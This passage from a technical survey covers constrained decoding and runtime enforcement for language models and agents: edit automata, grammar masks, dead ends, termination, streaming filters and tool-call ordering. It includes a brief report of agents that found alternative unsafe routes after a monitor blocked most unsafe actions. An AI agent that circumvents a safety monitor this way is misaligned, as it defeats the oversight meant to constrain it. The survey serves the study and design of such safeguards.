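*Supervisory control*, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as production lines, makes this difference explicit. A supervisor watches a sequence of events and may disable some of them. It can disable controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The theory also marks certain sequences as completed tasks. Let $K$ be the set of finite sequences that can occur under supervision, $K_m$ the completed tasks among them, and $\mathrm{Pre}(K_m)$ the set of all beginnings of completed tasks.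 The supervised system is *nonblocking* if

$$K = \mathrm{Pre}(K_m)$$

A system is nonblocking if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation completes a task. If the events are tokens and the completed tasks are the members of *L*, this means that every text the decoder can reach is a prefix of some member of *L*. A nonblocking system may still never complete a task. A production line may move the same part back and forth forever, just as a masked decoder may extend a list forever.

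Every token the model generates is a controllable event, meaning that a mask can block it, but an agent's transcript also contains text that other software inserts. Suppose the transcript must never contain a credit card number, and a customer lookup tool sometimes returns one. The mask cannot block the tool's answer, so it can guarantee the property only by blocking calls to the tool, even though most of them would do no harm.

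### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), show that some monitors can enforce more than safety properties without giving up transparency. When the program attempts an action, their *edit automaton* can suppress it, or insert an action of its own into the output while the attempted action waits. All its other operations follow from these two. It accepts an action by inserting a copy and then suppressing the original, and it halts the program by suppressing everything from then on.

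The extra power comes from pretending. The automaton lets the program believe that its actions have taken effect, while it actually stores them. Once the stored sequence satisfies the rule, the automaton releases all of it. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. The method works for *infinite renewal properties*, in which an endless execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. With $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ for "$\sigma'$ is a finite beginning of $\sigma$", the condition for every endless $\sigma$ is

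$$\sigma \in P \iff \{\sigma' \preceq \sigma : \sigma' \in P\} \text{ is infinite}$$

Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any renewal property that the empty sequence satisfies and that software can check on finite sequences. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. To enforce this rule, the automaton holds back the program's actions until the program writes the record. If the program never writes it, the automaton releases nothing.

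Termination is not a renewal property. Every finite execution satisfies it, so an endless execution has infinitely many valid beginnings but is still invalid. The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property either, because a valid endless execution can have only finitely many valid beginnings. For example, a program can open a second resource before it closes the first, then reopen the first before it closes the second, and so on. It closes everything it opens, but after the start at least one resource is always open, so the automaton would never release this valid execution.

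The counterpart for language models is software that stores the text until the end token, tests it, and then delivers either all of it or nothing. If delivering nothing counts as acceptable, the rule "the reader sees nothing or a complete member of *L*" is a renewal property, and this software enforces it. Masked decoding that sends each token to the reader immediately does not enforce it, because in an endless run the reader sees `[7,7,7,` and never the end of the list. With buffering, the reader of such a run sees nothing and waits forever.

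### What software can decide

The argument so far has mostly assumed that the monitor can work out whether a step is allowed. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider drop this assumption in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). They model the untrusted program as a Turing machine and give the enforcement mechanism the same computational limits. The rules that software can enforce by analysing a program before it runs are then exactly the decidable ones, those for which an algorithm always reaches a correct yes or no. They also correct Schneider's earlier result by showing that the class of rules he described is only an upper bound, because it contains some that no monitor can enforce. The rules that monitors can enforce are those in this class that could also be enforced by rewriting programs before they run.

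An ideal mask requires software that can decide whether a partial text is completable, meaning that it can still be extended into an acceptable output. Buffering, which waits for the finished text, only requires software that can test finished texts. Suppose that an acceptable output consists of a computer program that takes no input, the sign `#`, and a number *n* such that the program stops within *n* steps. Software can in principle test a finished output by running the program for *n* steps. But once the model has written the program and the `#`, the text is completable exactly when the program eventually stops. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so this requirement has no ideal mask, although buffering can enforce it.

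### Text and actions that cannot be withdrawn

A monitor can pretend that an action has happened only as long as nobody needs its real effect. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. Generated text is easier to hold back because the model can continue from its own tokens whether or not anyone else has read them. A tool call is more like the email, since the model usually needs the result before it can continue.

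Ray uses the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation to separate gates from edit automata. An edit automaton can store the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. A gate must allow or block an irreversible payment immediately. Blocking it interferes with the compliant sequence "pay, confirm", but allowing it breaks the rule if no confirmation follows. Gates therefore enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata.

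A mask could still guarantee the confirmation if, after a payment, it allowed only the tokens that spell the call to the confirmation tool. It would no longer be transparent, because it would also exclude harmless sequences in which the agent does something else before confirming. This works only if the agent does the confirming. If the customer has to confirm, the event is uncontrollable, and the designer would need a different rule, such as requiring confirmation before the payment.

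*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter for chatbots that stream their answers. The filter checks each chunk of text before the reader sees it. Its rules forbid pairs of patterns, such as the whole words "color" and "shape" in Frost's worked example, and a violation occurs when both patterns of a pair have appeared anywhere in the text. The filter then withholds the chunk that completed the pair and ends the stream, but it cannot recall the chunks already shown.

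| Chunk | Text so far | "color" present? | "shape" present? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `color` | `color` | for now | no | release |
| `s` and a space | `colors ` | no | no | release |
| `color` and a space | `colors color ` | yes, permanently | no | release |
| `shape` | `colors color shape` | yes, permanently | for now | withhold |

The first match disappears because the next letter turns "color" into "colors". The filter must therefore distinguish matches that further text can undo from matches that are permanent. Frost proves that the filter makes the same decision at every chunk boundary as a slower program that rescans the whole text each time. In tests, the two methods and a second implementation in another programming language agreed in all 101,653 cases using the production rules and all 100,345 cases using a public set of rules. Frost founded the company that makes the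 filter, and nobody outside the company had repeated the tests. The tests show that the filter applies its rules correctly, but they don't measure whether the rules catch harmful text.

The last row of the table also shows that the filter is not transparent. The next letter could have turned "shape" into "shapes", which the rule permits, and the filter would have released "shapes" if it had arrived as a single chunk. The way a text is split can therefore decide whether it gets through. Frost writes that the method makes the split into tokens irrelevant to the decision, which is true in the sense that the filter agrees with the rescanning program however the text is split.

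A filter could avoid this by holding back the last word until the next character arrived, which would cause a short delay. A mask would avoid it without delay by blocking the end token, spaces and punctuation after `shape`, so that the model has to continue the word, for example to "shapes" or "shaped". The text would obey the rule and generation would continue, though the sentence may have needed the singular.

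### Backtracking before a tool call

A decoder can also take back tokens that have not yet had any effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which does this to enforce rules about the order of tool calls. For example, a customer service agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. A developer writes these rules with operators like Before and After, and Agent-C translates them into logical formulas.

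The model first generates the name of a tool and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and lets the model try again. When the call is complete, a solver checks whether the sequence of calls so far, including the new one, has a continuation that satisfies all the rules. This is the completability test with tool calls in place of tokens. If the call fails, Agent-C discards it before it takes effect and goes back to the choice of tool. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read.

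This kind of backtracking is small-scale buffering that delays output by one tool call plus any repeated attempts. It lets the decoder use a test that needs the complete call, even if no mask could apply it token by token. For commercial models that do not expose their token probabilities, Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt the model again, which takes more computation.

Agent-C's theorem about complete sessions covers only those that end normally, so it does not guarantee that a call required by a rule with After will happen. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, an agent that opens a file must later close it. Agent-C accepts the opening because a later closing is possible. If the agent then tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state instead of forcing the missing call.

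Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed in compliance rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and compliant task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The increase in compliant task completion is the more informative result, because the soundness theorem already gives reason to expect full compliance.

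Blocking alone can give much worse results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study on the same family of benchmarks in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study and not a controlled comparison with Agent-C, so the gap may have causes other than the enforcement method.

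## Computing the mask and avoiding dead ends

A decoder can apply the completability rule only if it can tell, at every step, whether the text so far is the beginning of some acceptable output. Ordinary parsers and compilers check only whether a text is valid as it stands, and most beginnings of valid programs are not. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that standard grammar and type checkers therefore cannot be used for constrained decoding. The decoder needs a test for membership in the *prefix language* of *L*, the set of all completable prefixes.

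### Finite automata and dead ends

If a requirement is written as a regular expression, software can build this test from a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one character at a time and changes state after each. Some states are accepting, and a text is in *L* if the automaton is in an accepting state after the last character.

Suppose the output must be a code of exactly three digits from 1 to 4, each larger than the one before. The acceptable codes are `123`, `124`, `134` and `234`. The automaton has to track only how many digits it has read and which came last, so ten states are enough.

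A simple checker for this requirement would allow a digit if it is larger than the last one and the code has fewer than three digits. It would allow the end token once the code has three digits. This checker tests whether the text has broken a rule so far, which is weaker than testing whether it can still be completed. The table compares the two tests for a vocabulary of the four digits and the end token.

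| Text so far | Allowed by the weaker test | Allowed by the completability test |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `1`, `2`, `3`, `4` | `1`, `2` |
| `1` | `2`, `3`, `4` | `2`, `3` |
| `2` | `3`, `4` | `3` |
| `3` | `4` | (never reached) |
| `4` | nothing | (never reached) |
| `12` | `3`, `4` | `3`, `4` |
| `13` or `23` | `4` | `4` |
| `14`, `24` or `34` | nothing | (never reached) |
| any of the four codes | end token | end token |

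After `4`, the weaker test allows no token, because no digit is larger and the code is too short to end. The text `4` is a *dead end*, meaning that no continuation can turn it into a member of *L*. The text `3` is also a dead end, but the weaker test still allows one more digit after it, so looking a single token ahead would not detect it. If the model gives all allowed digits equal probability, 17 out of 24 runs under the weaker test, or about 71%, reach a dead end.

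To prevent this, software can remove the dead states from the automaton before decoding starts. It first marks the accepting states, then repeatedly marks every state with a transition into a marked state until it finds no more. In the example, it marks the states after `12` and after `13` or `23`, then those after `1` and `2`, and finally the start. The states after `3`, after `4` and after two digits ending in 4 stay unmarked, so the software deletes them and all transitions into them. Every remaining state has a path to an accepting state. A token is then allowed exactly when the automaton has transitions for all its characters, and the end token is allowed exactly in the accepting states.

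*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) notes that existing methods do not determine how long the completion will be. Masks for a token budget have to account for this length.

Dead ends can arise even when software combines two correct masks. The ideal mask for "exactly three digits" never gets stuck. Neither does the ideal mask for "each digit larger than the last", which allows the end token at any time. But if the decoder allows only the tokens that both masks allow, the result is the weaker test in the table. The remedy is to build a single automaton that tracks both rules, then trim it.

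When a mask is empty, the softmax has nothing to normalise, so the decoder needs another rule. It can report an error, go back and try another token, or relax the requirement. *LEGIT* (2026) describes a decoder that fills a page with identifiers, for example a store and then items from that store, without repeating any. If no eligible identifier is left, the decoder falls back to a looser mask that enforces only the grammar.

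*Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar fallback for names in generated code. If a database query needs a column name and the software's list of known columns is empty, the model may write any identifier. Once the model has declared a column, the stricter mask applies again. This fallback lets generation continue, but the text written under it has only the weaker guarantee. The paper also uses an empty list to detect a missing declaration before the model writes a wrong name.

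### Nested formats and the pushdown automaton

A finite automaton cannot handle brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need a separate state for each depth. A *pushdown automaton* adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. To check that brackets balance, it adds an item for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Its *configuration* at any moment is its current state together with the whole stack. Alpay and Senturk call a configuration *live* if some further text leads from it to acceptance. The mask allows a token if the automaton can reach at least one live configuration after reading it.

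The stack can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many configurations and software cannot mark them one by one. It can mark the symbols of the grammar instead. Suppose the output must be either a quoted name or a `person` object, and every `person` object must have a `manager` field containing another `person` object. No finite text can satisfy the rule for `person`, because each manager needs a manager. A correct mask must therefore block the opening brace at the first step. A parser that checks only for broken rules would allow the brace, and the decoder could then nest objects forever without the mask ever becoming empty.

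To find such rules, software first marks every symbol that has a rule containing only fixed text. It then marks every symbol that has a rule containing only fixed text and marked symbols, and repeats this step until it finds no more symbols to mark. The symbol `person` stays unmarked because its only rule contains `person`. Finally, the software deletes every rule that contains an unmarked symbol.

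After this cleaning, every symbol the parser still expects stands for at least one finite text. The output can be completed by writing one such text for each expected symbol, starting from the top of the stack. So if the parser rejects a text as soon as no rule fits, every text it has not rejected is completable. Many engines (the programs that compute masks) depend on this. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a common assumption that a parser ready for its next symbol can always reach acceptance. The `person` example shows how an uncleaned grammar can violate this assumption.

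### Tokens that span two grammar symbols

Most parsers use a *lexer* to group characters into the basic symbols of the grammar, such as names, numbers and brackets, and then check the order of these symbols. A language model's tokens have different boundaries from these symbols. In JSON, the single token `"]` can close a string and the list around it, while a long name may take several tokens.

Park and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small grammar. The symbol B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. An output must alternate between B and C, beginning with B and ending with C, as in `abac`. The vocabulary contains the tokens `a`, `b`, `c`, `ab`, `ac` and `aba`. If the decoder starts with `aba`, this one token contains a complete B and the first letter of the next symbol.

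That next symbol has to be a C. Suppose the software checks only completed symbols, and the model proposes `b`. The text would become `abab`, in which only the first B is complete, so the software allows the token. But the unfinished `ab` can now only become a second B, so the text is a dead end. The decoder can keep adding `b`s forever, because the second symbol never ends and is therefore never checked.

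Park and colleagues' engine, GreatGramma, avoids this by taking the unfinished symbol into account. Before decoding, it builds a table with an entry for every combination of lexer state and token. Each entry lists the possible symbol sequences, which consist of the symbols the token completes followed by one that the unfinished remainder could still become. For `aba` at the start, the sequences are BB and BC. The grammar accepts BC, so the mask allows the token. For `b` after `aba`, the only sequence is B, which the grammar does not accept at that point, so the mask blocks the token.

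Another method builds the vocabulary into the automaton. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* combines the automaton for the requirement with a second one that translates tokens into characters. The result reads whole tokens, even when a token spans more than one part of the requirement. If the requirement is one or more repetitions of `foo` followed by `d`, the single token `food` can supply the last repetition and the `d`. The same construction works for pushdown automata, provided the grammar is deterministic, meaning that the parser never has to pursue two possibilities at once.

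With this method, dead states have to be trimmed after the vocabulary has been built in. Suppose the vocabulary in the three-digit code example has `1`, `2`, `3` and the double token `34`, but no single `4`. The text `13` is still the beginning of `134`, but no token can supply the last digit. The published pseudocode allows every token on a transition out of the current state and has no trimming step, so a programmer who follows it has to remove the dead states separately. Mündler and colleagues note that missing characters are rare in practice because vocabularies include all common single characters. They conclude that if the text so far is completable, at least one allowed token always exists.

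### Masks that allow too much or too little

A mask can allow too much or too little. *ChopChop* calls a check on partial outputs *sound* if it accepts only completable texts, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Zhang and colleagues call a mask *non-blocking* if it never removes a valid continuation. The weaker test for three-digit codes is non-blocking in this sense, but it would count as blocking in supervisory control because it can get stuck.

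If a mask allows too many tokens, generation can get stuck or continue with no chance of finishing. An exact rule for when to allow the end token still prevents invalid outputs, but a lax rule can let them through.

Long tokens are a common cause of errors in the mask. SynCode, an engine from 2024, considers only the first two grammar symbols in each token. According to Li and colleagues, this makes it faster but lets some invalid tokens through. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* reports that an earlier method for code that accesses parts of an object had a similar fault and could accept a long token with a valid beginning and an invalid end.

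If a mask is too strict, the model cannot produce some valid outputs. Java, for instance, has types such as `List<List<T>>`. GreatGramma's lexer always takes the longest possible symbol, so it reads the last two characters as the single operator `>>`, but the parser requires two closing brackets there. With a Java grammar that includes such types, the mask would block valid programs. A mask that is too strict can also create dead ends by blocking every token that would complete the text.

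Even a mask that allows every valid text can distort the model's choice between texts if it excludes some ways of splitting them into tokens. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* gives an example with two possible function calls, each of which the model can write as two different token sequences.

| Function call | Spelling | Score | Does a token cross a symbol boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
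| `foo(123)` | first | 0.4 | yes |
| `foo(123)` | second | 0.2 | no |
| `bar(456)` | first | 0.3 | no |
| `bar(456)` | second | 0.1 | yes |

With all spellings allowed, `foo(123)` has a total score of 0.6 and `bar(456)` has 0.4. If the mask forbids tokens that cross a boundary, the scores fall to 0.2 and 0.3, so the second call ranks first. The grammar masks of Outlines, a widely used open-source engine, had this restriction when the paper appeared in 2024.

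Tests on real engines mostly check for masks that are too strict. Li and colleagues took 1,000 valid samples each of Java, Go and SQL and checked whether each engine allowed every token. Most engines passed more than 99% of the samples they could process. One called Formatron passed only about 67% of the SQL queries because it did not allow a query to rename a column. But an engine that allowed every token at every step would have scored 100%. For JSON, the test also included 2,072 invalid texts, and an engine passed if it rejected them at any point, so an engine with dead ends could pass too.

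Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem about declared names assumes the underlying engine computes its mask exactly. They support this assumption with tests on the kinds of grammar rule that their system generates, but do not prove it for the engine's code.

### A requirement with no computable mask

Software can compute ideal masks for some requirements that no context-free grammar describes, such as the rule that a program may use only declared names. Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite collection of grammars prepared in advance can enforce this rule without either allowing undeclared names or blocking declared ones. There are infinitely many possible sets of declared names, so two different sets would have to share one list of allowed names, which would be wrong for at least one of them. A decoder that updates the list as the model writes avoids this problem.

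For other requirements, no algorithm can compute the ideal mask, even if checking a finished output is easy. The earlier example of a program followed by a sufficient number of steps is one such requirement. Checking that output can take very long if the number is large, but the check is fast if the output has to contain a full record of the run instead of the number.

Let *L* be the set of texts `p#r`, where `p` is a program that takes no input and `r` is a complete record of its run. Each line of the record gives the contents of the machine's memory and the next instruction, and the last line shows that the program has halted.

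Software can decide whether a finished text is in *L*. It checks that the first line is the correct starting situation for `p`, that each later line follows from the one before by a single step, and that the machine has halted in the last line. The text is finite, so the check always ends.

As in the earlier example, the partial text `p#` is completable exactly when `p` halts, because only a halting run has a complete record to append.

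Suppose some algorithm computed the ideal mask for *L*. To find out whether a program `p` halts, we could feed the algorithm the text `p#` one character at a time and check whether the mask allows each one. If `p` halts, `p#` is the beginning of a member of *L*, so the mask allows every character. If `p` does not halt, `p#` is not completable, so the mask must block one of its characters. We could therefore decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no algorithm computes the ideal mask for *L*.

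A search through all continuations in order of length would find a completion if one existed, but would otherwise run forever and leave the decoder without a mask. *ChopChop* states the general result that completability can be undecidable even when software can check each individual program. The problem also affects masks that constrain the types and behaviour of programs.

Any mask that software can compute for this *L* must therefore allow some tokens that lead to dead ends, exclude some that could lead to an output in *L*, or both. A permissive mask could check only that the record is correct so far. Every finished output would be in *L*, but after a program that never halts, the decoder would write a correct record forever. A stricter mask could limit the whole output to a fixed length. The search for a completion would then be finite, though possibly very large, but the mask would exclude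 every longer output in *L*.

Two context-free grammars can cause the same problem. The proof uses the record of a fixed machine that can run any program, with the program written in the first line and every second line written backwards. A pushdown automaton can then compare two neighbouring lines, because a stack returns its items in reverse order. One grammar can check the steps from odd-numbered lines to even-numbered ones, and another can check the steps from even to odd. Software can compute an ideal mask for each grammar, but no algorithm can compute one for texts that satisfy both. By contrast, two rules expressed as finite automata can always be combined into one automaton, which can then be trimmed.

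### The cost of computing a mask

The simplest way to compute a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary, which can take more than 100,000 tests per step. Some engines avoid much of this work by arranging the vocabulary as a tree, so that if `ab` is impossible they can skip every token that begins with `ab`. Others calculate in advance which tokens are allowed or blocked regardless of what is on the parser's stack, and test only the rest during decoding.

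Li and colleagues move even more work to the preparation stage. They prove that, for a deterministic grammar, a finite automaton can read the lexer state and the parser's stack and decide whether a given token is allowed. Their engine, PSC, merges the automata for all tokens into one. At each step, it reads the stack once and retrieves a precomputed mask. The table below gives times for Java grammars and the 128,256-token vocabulary of the Llama 3 models. The two groups used different computers, so small differences mean little.

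| Engine | Preparation | Time per mask | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.5 seconds | 13.7 seconds | Park and colleagues |
| SynCode | 38 minutes | 49 milliseconds | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 minutes | 25 milliseconds | Park and colleagues |
| LLGuidance | not reported | 1.4 milliseconds | Li and colleagues |
| PSC | 7.8 minutes | 0.0024 milliseconds | Li and colleagues |

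PSC's preparation for SQL takes up to about 80 minutes and 255 gibibytes of memory. It is done once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary, and others can reuse the result. For a new JSON format, preparation takes about half a minute to a minute. In Li and colleagues' tests, decoding with PSC was almost as fast as decoding without a mask.

The work of computing the masks also depends on how the grammar is written. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language give identical masks at every step, because the two mask rules refer only to *L* and not to any grammar. But one grammar can still require more work than the other. For texts made of some number of `a`s followed by the same number of `b`s, they compare two equivalent grammars, one of which has a redundant extra symbol. Their standard translation produces an automaton with 8 control states from the grammar without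 the extra symbol and one with 15 from the grammar that has it.

The difference can grow with the length of the text. For example, two grammars can describe the set of all texts made of the letters `a` and `b`. One builds a text letter by letter, and an engine does a constant amount of work for each letter. The other defines a text as a single letter or two shorter texts joined together, with a separate rule for the empty text. With this grammar, an engine that records every way of splitting the text must add $t(t-1)/2$ entries at letter $t$, or 499,500 at the thousandth letter. Both grammars give the same mask, which allows everything at every step.

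Alpay and Senturk prove that an engine must do quadratic work per token on this second grammar if it keeps all possible parses in a form that it can list efficiently. A mask requires only the set of allowed tokens, so the lower bound does not apply to engines that discard the parses. Rewriting a grammar for speed therefore does not change what the model can write or how probable each output is, as long as the language stays the same.

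## Why masked generation may never finish

If an engine computes every mask exactly, it enforces the safety part of a requirement. The liveness part, that the run stops, still depends on the model's probabilities. An endless run can be possible and still have probability zero, just as a fair coin flipped forever could in principle never land heads. Users therefore need to know how likely an endless run is.

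### When a run stops with probability one

Suppose the end token has probability at least $\varepsilon$ at every step, whatever the text so far. The run then survives each step with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so

$$\Pr(\text{still running after } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at most 0.7% of runs are still going after 500 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. The bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so an endless run has probability zero.

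*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) shows that many models have such an $\varepsilon$. A model computes its scores from its internal state, a list of numbers. If these numbers stay within fixed bounds, so do the scores, and the softmax gives the end token at least some fixed positive probability. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) calls a model *tight* if it stops with probability one under plain sampling, and proves that every language model built on the transformer, today's standard design, is tight.

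The lower bound may also fall as the text grows, provided it does not fall too fast. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be a lower bound on the end token's probability at step $t$ that depends only on $t$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that the model is tight if the sum $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots$ is infinite. Since $1-\varepsilon_t \le e^{-\varepsilon_t}$, the probability that generation continues past step $n$ is at most $e^{-(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_n)}$, which tends to 0 when the sum is infinite.

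Du and colleagues give examples of both cases. In the first, the end token has probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The chance that a run continues past step $n$ is $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdots \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$, which tends to zero, so the run stops with probability one, but its average length is infinite. In the second, the end token's probability falls exponentially, from 0.5 to 0.27 to 0.12 and so on. It never reaches zero, but only about 70.2% of runs ever stop.

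### How a mask undoes the guarantee

A mask gives the end token probability zero whenever the text is incomplete, so the model's own $\varepsilon$ no longer applies. Blocking the end token at some steps does not by itself prevent generation from finishing. Du and colleagues describe a model that can stop only at every second step, with probability 0.1 each time, and it still eventually stops with probability one. Generation may never finish when the text can keep moving further from any point where the mask allows the end token.

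Suppose a model's vocabulary is `(`, `)` and the end token, and its output must be one outer pair of brackets with any balanced brackets inside, as in `(()())`. The model always gives `(` probability 0.3, `)` 0.2 and the end token 0.5. Without a mask, fewer than one run in a thousand gets past ten tokens. With the mask, the first token must be `(`. While any bracket is open, the mask removes the end token, and renormalisation raises the probability of `(` to 0.6 and of `)` to 0.4. Once the outer bracket closes, the mask allows only the end token, so the run stops.

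Let $x$ be the probability that an open bracket ever closes. With probability 0.4, the next token closes it. With probability 0.6, the model opens another bracket inside it. The inner bracket then has to close, and after that the outer one still has to. Each of these has probability $x$, so

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6\,x^2$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the correct one is 2/3. Let $x_n$ be the probability that the bracket closes within $n$ tokens. Then $x_0 = 0$ and $x_{n+1} \le 0.4 + 0.6\,x_n^2$. If $x_n$ is at most 2/3, then $x_{n+1}$ is at most $0.4 + 0.6 \cdot \frac49 = \frac23$, so by induction no $x_n$ exceeds 2/3. A run with one open bracket therefore finishes with probability 2/3, and a run with five finishes with probability $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%.

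If each token opens a bracket with probability $p$ and closes one with probability $1-p$, the run finishes with probability one when $p$ is at most 1/2, and with probability $(1-p)/p$ otherwise. At $p = 0.4$, an open bracket takes five tokens to close on average. At $p = 0.5$, it still closes with probability one, but the average wait is infinite.

A transformer can have the probabilities in this example, so masking can make a tight model non-tight. Real models do not have fixed probabilities, however, and a model trained on ordinary JSON rarely nests very deeply.

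Requirements that a finite automaton can describe do not have this problem under plain sampling. Suppose the automaton reads whole tokens, has $N$ states and contains no dead states. From any state, some path of at most $N-1$ tokens leads to an accepting state, where the mask allows the end token. If every allowed token has probability at least $\delta$, then from any state the run stops within the next $N$ steps with probability at least $\delta^N$. The probability that the run is still going after $kN$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\delta^N)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Transformers have such a $\delta$, because the argument about bounded scores applies to every token and renormalisation never lowers an allowed token's probability.

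This guarantee is weak in practice. If $\delta$ is one in a million and there are ten states, $\delta^N$ is $10^{-60}$. Generation that finishes with probability one can then still take longer than any computer could run.

### Decoders that discard unlikely tokens

Many decoders choose each token from only part of the vocabulary. Top-*k* sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens, *nucleus sampling* draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, and *greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. Suppose the end token has probability 0.01 at every step and three other tokens have probability 0.33 each. Plain sampling stops after 100 steps on average, but top-3 sampling never stops, because the end token always ranks fourth.

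Welleck and colleagues construct a small neural network in which the end token always ranks last but keeps a probability above a fixed minimum. They prove that plain sampling from this network stops with probability one, while any decoder that drops at least the lowest-ranked token runs forever with probability one.

The proof shows only that such a network exists, so Welleck and colleagues also measured trained ones. They gave each model the first ten tokens of sentences from Wikipedia and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, 12.35% of continuations from a simple recurrent network and 1.53% from an LSTM (a recurrent network with a better memory) reached the limit. At most 0.13% from either network did so under top-*k* or nucleus sampling, and none did under plain sampling. For GPT-2, a small transformer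 from 2019, 37.91% of greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. The lower limit makes this figure harder to interpret, since some of those runs might have stopped later.

If the decoder applies the mask before top-*k* sampling and fewer than *k* tokens remain, the sampling step discards none of them. Inside a JSON string, however, the mask allows most of the vocabulary, and the closing quotation mark may stay outside the top *k* at every step. If it does, the run cannot end, because the mask blocks the end token until the string closes.

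### Models built to stop

Welleck and colleagues propose modifying top-*k* and nucleus sampling so that the decoder always keeps the end token among the candidates. They prove that a decoder stops with probability one if the model's internal state is bounded and the decoder never gives the end token less probability than the model does.

Greedy decoding needs a different remedy, because it picks only the top-ranked token. For this case they designed the *self-terminating* language model, which computes the end token's probability $\alpha_t$ separately from the others:

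$$\alpha_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1-\varepsilon)\,s_i$$

Each $s_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its state at step $i$. Every factor in the product is below $1-\varepsilon$, so $\alpha_t$ rises with $t$ and stays above $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Once $\alpha_t$ passes 1/2, the end token is more probable than any other token, so greedy decoding stops. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this happens after at most 693 steps.

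In the GPT-2 test, the change reduced the share of unfinished continuations from 37.91% to zero. But it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 20.92 to 27.25. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, suspect that the steadily rising end probability is to blame. They give the example of a model trained on "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", the end token should be fairly probable. Once the model has continued with a comma, the probability should drop sharply, which the self-terminating formula does not allow. Their version puts a rising floor under the probability and lets it move freely above that:

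$$\alpha_t = s_t + (1-s_t)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right)$$

The lower bound on the probability of the end-of-sequence token at step $t$, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, still tends to 1 as $t$ grows, so greedy decoding, top-*k* sampling, nucleus sampling and beam search all eventually stop. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69 with this bound, compared with 20.72 with the ordinary softmax.

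At that setting, though, the guarantee comes too late to be useful. The floor passes 1/2 only after about 69,000 tokens, but GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. In Choi and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, 23% of continuations were still unfinished after 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary softmax. That difference is well within the variation between training runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, the unfinished share fell to 7%, but perplexity rose to 21.63.

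Neither design helps while a mask blocks the end token. Both multiply the probabilities of all other tokens by $1-\alpha_t$, but renormalisation cancels this factor when the mask removes the end token. In the bracket example, a self-terminating model with the same preference for opening brackets would still fail to finish a third of its runs, even with $\alpha_t$ at 0.999.

### Masking and true conditioning

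The bracket run goes wrong because the mask leaves `(` more likely than `)`, as it is in the model, even though each additional open bracket makes finishing less likely. A decoder could avoid this by running the model without a mask and discarding every output that is not in *L*. The outputs it keeps follow the model's distribution conditioned on *L*, which excludes endless runs because *L* contains only finished outputs.

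Alpay and Senturk derive the token probabilities that would produce this distribution directly. Let $h(u)$ be the probability that the model, continuing from the text $u$ without a mask, finishes with a member of *L*. The conditioned probability of the next token $v$ is

$$p(v \mid u, L) = p(v \mid u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}$$

In Alpay and Senturk's example with two acceptable outputs, `a` and `ba`, $h$ is 0.064 at the start and 0.01 after `b`, so the formula lowers the probability of starting with `b` from 0.4 under the mask to 0.0625. They prove that the two methods agree at a given step exactly when $h$ is the same after every allowed token.

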